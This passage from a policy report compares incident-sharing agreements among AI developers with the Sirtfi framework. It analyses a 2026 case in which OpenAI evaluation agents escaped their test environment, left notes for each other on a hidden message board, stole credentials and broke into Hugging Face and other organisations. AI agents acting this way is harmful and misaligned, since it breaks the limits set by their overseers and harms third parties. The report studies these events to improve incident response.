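The successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI, which DHS announced in an official notice on 1 July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints its members, who sit on sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils. Its initial term is two years, which the secretary of homeland security can extend, according to ExecutiveGov.

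The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* calls this a key difference from CIPAC, but HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that CIPAC also operated outside that Act. The exemption therefore restores the main thing companies lost, the ability to talk to officials in private. It does not change antitrust law or protect a company from a victim's lawsuit.

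ANCHOR-CI may suit AI developers better than CIPAC did. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that CIPAC's charter had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity, and that the agency wanted to include operators that had no clear place in the old structure. The cross-sector councils are meant for emerging threats, so a developer could reasonably ask for a seat on one, regardless of what happens to the planned AI-ISAC.

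But these councils exist to advise the government. They might help developers and officials agree in advance on how to handle a runaway agent. ANCHOR-CI does not protect the e-mail Halden sends Quayside at two in the morning, because no official takes part and no council is meeting.

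## What AI developers have agreed with each other and with governments

Legal protection would make it safer for Halden, the invented developer whose agent broke into the hosting platform Quayside, to send a warning. But only a law or something Halden had signed could require it to send one.

AI developers have signed several agreements since March 2025. Most concern research findings or each company's control of its own models. Only the newest, the Paris call of November 2026, seems to include a promise to warn anyone about an incident, and it is unclear who would receive the warning.

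### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main agreement between developers is the one that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025. It restricts sharing to member firms, according to the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Its published descriptions of the agreement list no required security practices, so membership seems to be the only requirement for taking part.

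Members may share information in three categories. The table applies them to Halden's incident, on the assumption that Halden is a member.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What Halden could share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, poisoned training data | Any weakness in its model's safeguards that the incident exposed |
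| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Probably little, because the category covers attacks on frontier models, and here a model was the attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, or for acting autonomously | The agent's ability to steal and use an access key |

Quayside would receive none of this, because it is shared only among members. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also involved companies inside and outside the sharing arrangement, since OpenAI was one of the six companies in the Forum's pilot and Hugging Face was not.

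The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum published nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- incident response
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

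The entry for incident response covers only preparation. A member may use what it learns to work out procedures and countermeasures "in advance".

This still allows a member under attack to search its logs for a network address that another member had shared, because threat detection is itself a permitted use. However, nothing on the list clearly allows a member to warn an outsider. If a member learned through the Forum that Halden's agent had also entered a hospital, the member would presumably have to ask Halden before phoning the hospital.

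None of the Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of the agreement mentions a duty to notify or to help. The text that the companies signed might contain one, but the Forum consistently calls the sharing voluntary. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Forum also said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The closest the Forum has come to incident notification is helping to notify researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports. A warning about an active intruder would be more urgent than these research notices, which can usually wait until after a weekend. The brief describes the participants as the teams who build technical solutions to the risks, and they may not be the people who can stop a model at night.

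### A year of sharing without figures

The Frontier Model Forum's brief claims that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum's earlier progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, is slightly more specific. It reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. Neither document gives the number of reports or describes a single case.

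The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, wrote of the agreement that "details on implementation and use are unclear". It was relying on the 2025 announcement, but the criticism still largely holds even though the Forum has published more since then. Some secrecy is sensible because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a yearly count of reports would reveal much less. Outsiders could see from the homeland security inspector general's figures that Automated Indicator Sharing had lost most of its volume, whereas a similar collapse at the Forum could go unnoticed.

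The best-documented use of the Forum is to counter commercial copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attacks on their models. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Sharing is easy in this case because every participant is a victim, the suspected culprits are outside the group, and a report embarrasses no member. The case is therefore weak evidence that a member would report a break-in by its own agent.

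In its progress update, the Forum also announced a plan to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The May brief still described this expansion as future work, and there has been no public sign since that the pilot has begun. The pilot could bring in companies such as xAI, for which the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence of systematic sharing with the industry. Hosting platforms and outside evaluators would apparently have to wait longer.

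### Emergency capabilities that developers have declared

Sirtfi requires members to declare that they have an incident response capability with enough authority to act (OS6). The Forum's published descriptions contain no such requirement, but some developers have described their incident response capabilities in answers to a Future of Life Institute survey.

OpenAI answered that it could quickly roll its models back to an earlier version worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It had on-call staff and designated incident leads. It had also rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

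Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave more specific answers. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version within 12 hours and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. It also reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a protocol for contacting government agencies at any hour.

These are self-attestations, as in Sirtfi, but the details make them more useful. Quayside's security officer could decide that Z.ai's figure of 12 hours was far too long for an intruder to remain in her systems. She could also ask whether rolling back a model would stop an agent already running, which is not obvious. Neither company described a contact for other companies to call.

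### Sharing through the United States government

American developers can also share information through CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), which is entirely voluntary, explains how to send the JCDC information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities.

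The most useful part is a checklist of what to include in a notice. Among its many items are:

- the network addresses involved, when they were active, and what the attacker used them for;
- the model's name, version and developer, and any agent or outside platform in use;
- the external systems to which the model may have had direct access;
- how confident the sender is;
- what anyone has done about the problem so far.

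CISA accepts incomplete reports, which is sensible when the sender is still investigating. Sirtfi doesn't specify what a notice should contain, so a framework for AI developers could copy much of this checklist. It would need some changes, because the checklist assumes a malicious attacker and has fields for the attacker's identity, tools and habits. Halden would have to describe its own agent in those fields and add which run the agent belonged to and whether it had stopped.

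The playbook's published contact is a CISA e-mail address, which people outside the JCDC may also use. CISA checks and anonymises what it receives, adds what it knows, and may pass the result on according to its Traffic Light Protocol label. It may also identify and notify victims. Halden could therefore write to CISA, and CISA could write to Quayside, but the playbook does not require either to do so.

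The playbook is also narrow in scope. It excludes "AI safety topics", which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network, the playbook would cover the intrusion but not the danger to patients. CISA expects organisations to handle such dangers under their own procedures, though in a real emergency the same people would probably handle both the intrusion and the danger to patients.

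The government has also planned a separate centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, is a membership body through which organisations in a sector such as banking or water exchange threat information. The White House called for an AI version in its 2025 strategy and gave the lead to the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, the CISA official, said the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still discussing how government and industry would share leadership and how to avoid duplicating what companies already do.

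A different group did start in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by AI systems and coordinate the response. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name any. President Trump had ordered the collaboration in June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a "cybersecurity clearinghouse" in the 2 June order, which is probably the same group.

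Unlike the Forum, the group includes organisations that an agent might attack, but its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. Suppose Halden's model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. The group could tell the hospitals and save other developers from investigating the same flaw. If Halden's agent has already used the flaw to enter a hospital, the hospital also needs to know which machines the agent reached and how to remove it. Helping with that is not the group's announced purpose, though contacts made through the group might help.

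### A standards body of the developers' own

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the companies had already been cooperating for several weeks. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release.

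On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. As of November 2026, there was no reliable report that it had launched.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, certifying outside auditors and reporting safety incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. She adds that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The incident rules could become the first common reporting standard for leading developers, but it isn't clear who would receive the reports. A report sent only to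 the Authority would help Quayside only if the Authority passed it on quickly.

The Authority might also struggle to get candid reports if it punished the companies that sent them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. It finds that systems seldom combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable, because the two aims often require opposite designs. The usual solution is to run separate systems, and the American aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

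Membership is also undecided. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's fuller Chinese account of the plan, reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should run tests itself.

Smaller companies worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and CNA quotes his complaint about "who gets to participate". He has a commercial interest, but his argument is stronger for incident response than for competition. An agent can break into a small developer or a hosting platform as easily as into Google, so a capability threshold that makes sense for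 testing models would be a poor way to decide who gets a warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia were not in its pilot.

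Each signatory commits itself to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, and ensures among other things that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

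The first commitment closely fits the incidents of that summer, and Halden would plainly have broken it. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the company's staff should promptly identify the problem, fix it and report to the board committee. The text does not mention the organisation whose systems the model entered. A generous reader could argue that fixing the problem includes telling that organisation, but a company could satisfy the ordinary meaning of the words by repairing its test environment.

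The accord provides for an outside check on each company, which Sirtfi lacks, but it does not give companies the duty to each other that Sirtfi members have. The outside check is loosely defined. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common auditor and no single testing method.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use one of these meetings to exchange names and telephone numbers, which would require no new law and very little money.

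### The Paris call and the SAFE draft

The Paris call for AI safety and security, announced in November 2026, comes closer to what Quayside needs. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed it, along with the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings, and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. One stated aim is "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats".

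On a generous reading, the promise to shut systems down resembles Sirtfi's requirement for authority to contain an incident, and the early warnings resemble its duty to notify. But a company could give an early warning to a government, the other signatories or the public without notifying the victim. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all three of the Forum's agreement, the White House accord and the Paris call, because Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the last. If Halden's agent entered several companies' systems, different promises might apply to each company, and Halden's lawyers would have to work out which promises applied to whom.

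SAFE, the Linux Foundation's draft exchange for AI incidents, has the clearest provision for warning victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists "timely notification to any affected organizations" among the draft's principles. This wording would cover Quayside and the hospital, whether or not they were members, though "timely" would be as vague here as it is in Sirtfi.

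Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects SAFE's reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary but fails to cross it never makes the news. These reports may also be easier to obtain, since a company can describe a near miss without admitting that it harmed anyone.

### Legal duties to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require reports to authorities, so they do not replace a promise between peers. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also requires developers to give users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents to them, which is the nearest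 legal equivalent to a security contact. California and New York had only bills on AI incident reporting when Wei and Heim surveyed the law in July 2025, but both have since enacted laws. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to notify its government rapidly, but had not yet published draft legislation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). An authority that received Halden's report could warn Quayside, but even the shortest European deadline would allow a stolen key to stay usable for two days.

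### The arrangements compared with Sirtfi

The table leaves out the AI-ISAC and the July coordination group, whose rules are not clear enough to compare.

| Arrangement | Who may join | What a member must show | Contact for incidents | What a member must share | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirtfi, version 2 | Identity providers and services in a federation | A declaration that it meets sixteen assertions | A security contact in the federation metadata | Warnings to other members that an investigation suggests are involved, and answers to requests for help | The registrar, and only that the claim and contact exist |
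| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Forum members | Membership | None announced | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary | No outside check announced |
| CISA's playbook | JCDC partners, though others may send information | Nothing | One address at CISA | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary | Nobody, because it imposes no duties |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Incident reports, under rules still to come | Possibly auditors that it certifies |
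| White House accord | Six companies so far | Four layers of internal and external control | None | No duty to inform other companies | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris call | Open to new signatories | Some independent testing of its models | Unclear | Early warnings, to unspecified recipients, and information about models' capabilities and risks | Unclear |

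## How AI developers handled cross-organisational incidents in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, neither company seems to have promised to warn the other about incidents. Hugging Face is not among the Frontier Model Forum's listed firms, and the White House accord and the Paris call did not yet exist. The companies realised on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that they were investigating the same incident. They found out because OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about some stolen credentials.

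OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest record of who knew what. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent review the same day. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't test OpenAI's account of the earlier alerts or of its later contact with Hugging Face.

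### Missed warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and they too found the message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

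Another alert came on 5 July, after agents overloaded a program from the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its research systems. Responders found that agents had taken control of the program. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported a flaw in the program to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day.

The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Yet one team had seen it in May, and the staff on call had seen it eight days earlier. An agreement between companies would not have done much to close this gap between teams. InCommon's exercises revealed a similar gap at universities.

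The report to JFrog went better, since OpenAI sent it a day after finding the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 28 July that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities. Software companies have handled such reports for decades, so OpenAI presumably knew whom to tell and what to send. Reporting a defect in someone else's product is also easier than reporting a break-in by one's own agents. But a report about a defect in JFrog's product gave Hugging Face no reason to look for intruders.

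### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, said it did not know which model powered them, and gave an e-mail address for security concerns. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

OpenAI responded as a customer, contacting Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a new internal alert led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. The staff saw no connection with the Hugging Face break-in at first.

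On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in on its systems, and that its evidence included the same account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI publicly said that its models were responsible.

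Accounts differ on when the companies were first in touch. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the customer inquiry to 16 July. The one-day difference is minor, but a Reuters article conflicts more seriously. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) dates the first communication about the hack to on or around 20 July, citing Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the article but did not identify them.

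Both versions could be true. A customer's question about its data might have gone to an account manager or a support queue without Wolf hearing about it. If so, OpenAI had contacted the company three days earlier but hadn't reached the people who needed to know.

OpenAI took a long time to discover the intrusion but told Hugging Face promptly once it knew, so opinions of its speed depend on which of those two points they measure from. Wolf said in a BBC interview that OpenAI had informed his company quickly, according to Fakti.bg's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*. The Wall Street Journal counted roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

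Reports to the authorities do not seem to have helped the companies find each other. Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, a spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. No published account credits an official with connecting the two companies.

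### The hostname in Hugging Face's evidence

The hostname might have let Hugging Face identify OpenAI sooner. OpenAI's report shows that Hugging Face had the hostname by 20 July, but not when Hugging Face first noticed it. The report does not mention any attempt to contact OpenAI about it. If Reuters is right about the first communication, any earlier attempt to contact OpenAI failed.

Hugging Face may simply have identified the source of the activity late. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and was still assessing the damage on 16 July. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns* reports that Wolf told the BBC the activity came from many different network addresses and that his company at first had no idea of its source.

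Alternatively, the responders may have seen the name without recognising it, because companies often give internal servers names that mean nothing to outsiders. Members would then need a way to look up which developer a server belongs to, as well as a register of contacts. Developers may not want to publish a list of their servers because attackers could use it, but a coordinator could hold the list and answer members' queries.

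### Safety filters that blocked the investigation

Hugging Face also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's actions, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

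The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which turned down "a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, as saying that using them was also slower and more expensive.

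The delay was probably short, since Hugging Face said its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller victim without the hardware to run a large model might have waited much longer. Hugging Face did not object to safety filters as such, and it told the providers about its experience.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a "trusted access program", which lets approved users work without the restrictive filters. This access would have been more useful before the attack. A framework for AI developers could extend Sirtfi's duty to collaborate (IR4) by asking model providers to approve members' response teams in advance. Providers would need to check those teams carefully, because an attacker who joined under false pretences would get the same access.

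Even with such access, a victim has reasons to run its own model. Hugging Face pointed out that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems. If it had used OpenAI's models that week, it would have sent its evidence to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

### Sirtfi's duties applied to the incident

The table uses the record to show what Sirtfi's assertions might have changed if OpenAI, Hugging Face and the other companies involved had all belonged to a framework that included them. It omits the two assertions on patching and vulnerability management, which concern prevention. The intrusion was over by 13 July, so most of the remaining assertions could at best have helped the companies identify the source before 20 July.

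| Duty | What happened | What the duty would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| IR1: supply a contact | Hugging Face published a security address. OpenAI took reports of flaws through Bugcrowd. | Little, unless Hugging Face recognised the hostname and could not find anyone to call |
| IR2: answer requests for help | Hugging Face answered OpenAI on 20 July | Perhaps four days, if Hugging Face had asked every developer on 16 July to search its records |
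| IR3: notify others, applied to OpenAI | OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials | Nothing, because OpenAI had not recognised its own part any earlier |
| IR3: notify others, applied to Hugging Face | OpenAI's hostname was in the evidence by 20 July | Up to a week, depending on when Hugging Face found and recognised the name |
| IR4: collaborate | The companies investigated together from 20 July | Nothing before then, though perhaps fuller access to the agents' records afterwards |
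| IR5: respect privacy | No dispute over personal data became public | Nothing |
| IR6: use the Traffic Light Protocol | Hugging Face described the attack to everyone in general terms | Little, because labels make private sharing easier but do not require it |
| OS3: use threat intelligence | OpenAI read about an attack by unidentified agents and asked about its own data | Perhaps three days, if it had also checked its own agents |
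| OS4: suspend access | OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and Hugging Face replaced its own after the break-in | Nothing |
| OS5: be able to contact users | Hugging Face publicly advised users to replace their access tokens | Nothing |
| OS6: have authority to contain an incident | Staff saw no need to stop the evaluation on 27 June, but began stopping it on 19 July | Nothing, unless the June decision was due to a lack of authority |
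| TR1 and TR2: keep usable logs | OpenAI later reconstructed much of what the agents did | Nothing, because the staff did not find the relevant records in time |
| UR1 and UR2: set rules and tell users | The agents went beyond the limits of their test environment | Nothing |

IR3 would have affected Hugging Face sooner than OpenAI, because a victim may learn that another member's systems are involved before that member does. Hugging Face could have e-mailed OpenAI to say "your server appears in our logs" without accusing it of anything. At that stage, Hugging Face might well have assumed that someone had broken into OpenAI too.

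OpenAI would also have benefited from such an e-mail. Its agents kept running after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC that day, and the agents gained much of that access between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. If Hugging Face had written on 14 or 15 July, OpenAI might have stopped the runs before the agents gained this access.

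OpenAI's routine request to replace stolen credentials solved the case, though OpenAI sent it before it knew that its agents had caused the break-in. This supports EGI's practice of sending a short warning on first suspicion. If OpenAI had waited for a complete account of its agents' activity, the two investigations might have stayed separate for longer.

### Asking every developer to search its records

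Hugging Face knew on 16 July that the attacker was a system of AI agents. Few organisations were running such systems on that scale, so Hugging Face could have asked each large developer to check whether the agents were its own. Sirtfi's duty to answer requests for help would cover such a request without any new assertion, although it requires only a "timely" response, which again sets no deadline.

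The stolen credentials would have been useful to search for, because agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board inside OpenAI's systems on 11 July. OpenAI therefore held the matching evidence for nine days before anyone made the connection.

Hugging Face could have made the request without revealing the credentials to its competitors by sending a hash of each one, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into a long random credential. Each developer could then have hashed any credentials it found in its agents' files and transcripts and compared the two lists. A match would have been strong evidence of involvement. The search would have taken some work, and it would have succeeded only if the developer looked in the right files.

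Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why leading developers weren't already analysing their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". One reason, according to Reuters' sources, is that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A request that gives exact dates and hashes would reduce how much they have to read.

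The method can fail if a developer lies, or searches badly and answers no in good faith. It also fails if the attacker uses an open-weight model on private machines, because no developer would have a record. Hugging Face considered this possible in July. It also suspected that someone might instead have removed the safeguards from a commercial model. In that case, the provider would have to search its customers' conversations, where privacy is a much larger obstacle than it is for internal test runs.

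Even a refusal or a false answer would leave a record, so a developer that falsely denied responsibility would be easier to catch than one that nobody had asked.

### What might have prevented the break-in

These measures all start after an intrusion, so none of them would have prevented this one. The response of 5 July was the better opportunity.

OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May and created files on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. Still, if the responders had asked on 5 July which outside organisations the agents had reached, they might have found the May activity. IR3 would then have required a warning to Hugging Face several days before the intrusion began.

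The warning might have been of little use to Hugging Face, since the agents later used a different set of exposed credentials. The bigger effect would probably have been at OpenAI, where managers might not have restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July if they had known that agents had already entered accounts at another company. But no Sirtfi assertion requires an organisation to ask this question. TR1 requires an organisation to be able to use its logs in an incident, which OpenAI could do.

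A framework for AI developers should therefore also require a developer whose agents escape their limits to search its records for contact with outside systems before restarting the evaluation. The search would delay testing by some days. In July 2026, that delay would have been small compared with the rebuilding and the pauses in training that followed.

OpenAI has since said it is writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around another company's security. It also plans to decide who may pause a run and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI can judge for itself when notice is appropriate, just as Sirtfi's members can judge what counts as "timely".

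### Working together after 20 July

Once the companies made the connection, they cooperated quickly. Delangue thanked OpenAI's team for 24 hours of close work and said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. OpenAI also contributed to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that Hugging Face published a week later.

Hugging Face and OpenAI disagreed about access to the agents' records. Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, the records of what they did at each step, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. OpenAI offered a public report instead, which a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) would follow a review with outside advisers. The report appeared on 26 August, 37 days after the companies had connected their investigations. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about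 1,300 transcripts.

Sirtfi's duty to collaborate might not have settled this, because it does not specify which records a member must hand over. Hugging Face's responders needed to know quickly what the agents had taken and whether they had left anything behind, while outside researchers could wait. OpenAI could have given Hugging Face the relevant transcripts under TLP:AMBER+STRICT within days and later published a version without live credentials or details of unfixed flaws.

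### Other organisations the agents reached

The incident also affected organisations other than Hugging Face. In an update on 28 July, eight days after recognising its part in the break-in, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts at four online services and that it would "notify service owners directly". OpenAI's later report gives no dates for the notices.

Among other places, the agents reached an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on Modal's machines. Forlini reports that Hugging Face revised its timeline on 29 July to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Hugging Face could have avoided the need for this revision by sending Modal the relevant passage before publication, as responders often do.

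The case also leaves unclear whom a developer should notify. Modal could appear in a register of security contacts, but the customer who wrote the application probably would not, and neither would the person whose account the agents used at the third company. A developer would have to ask the service to warn its customer, which TLP:AMBER permits. The framework should state whether the developer's duty ends with that request. I would require the developer to confirm that the warning arrived, since the customer has no contract with the developer and no other way to find out.

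### Other incidents of 2026

The July break-in was the best documented of several. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's 30 July announcement covered three organisations and evaluations going back to April.

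The table compares these cases with the breach of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and the attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada. "Unknown" marks a date that the accounts cited here do not establish.

| Event | Developer aware | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
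| OpenAI agents in four accounts at four services, July | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI promised notices on 28 July | 28 July |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian Medicare portal, June | August | 10 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Meta model in tests before release, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late August |
| Agents at Library and Archives Canada, May and June | No developer confirmed | September, by Transluce | Unknown |

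The middle columns have the most gaps, although they matter most for incident response. A public announcement shows that a developer admitted an incident, but not whether the victim heard in time to act. Developers could fill these gaps by publishing the dates when each incident began, when staff recognised it, and when they told the affected organisation. These dates would be of little use to an attacker once the incident was over.

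OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection, but in the Medicare case it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it identified the breach. The notice went out 15 days after OpenAI published its plan to clarify who handles such notices, and at least 72 days after the event.

Sirtfi's duty to notify might have changed the outcome here, because OpenAI knew of the breach for at least ten days without reporting it. But the portal would have had to be a member, and the duty would have needed a deadline, since OpenAI could have argued that waiting a few weeks while it investigated was reasonable. A requirement to report within three days of recognising the breach would have brought the notice forward by at least a week.

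A developer may have legal reasons to delay notifying others of an incident. In the week of OpenAI's August report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Nothing published shows that legal concerns delayed the notice to Australia, but any lawyer advising a developer would have noticed these demands.

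Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's admission and at least three months after the earliest test it described. OpenAI did not identify the June breach in Australia until August. The timing suggests that the news from Hugging Face led developers to search older records, though some of these reviews may already have been under way. If so, one victim's public statement prompted more checking than any agreement then in force, and a direct request to every developer in July might have prompted the same searches sooner.

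## Whether self-attestation reflects real practice, and what verification adds

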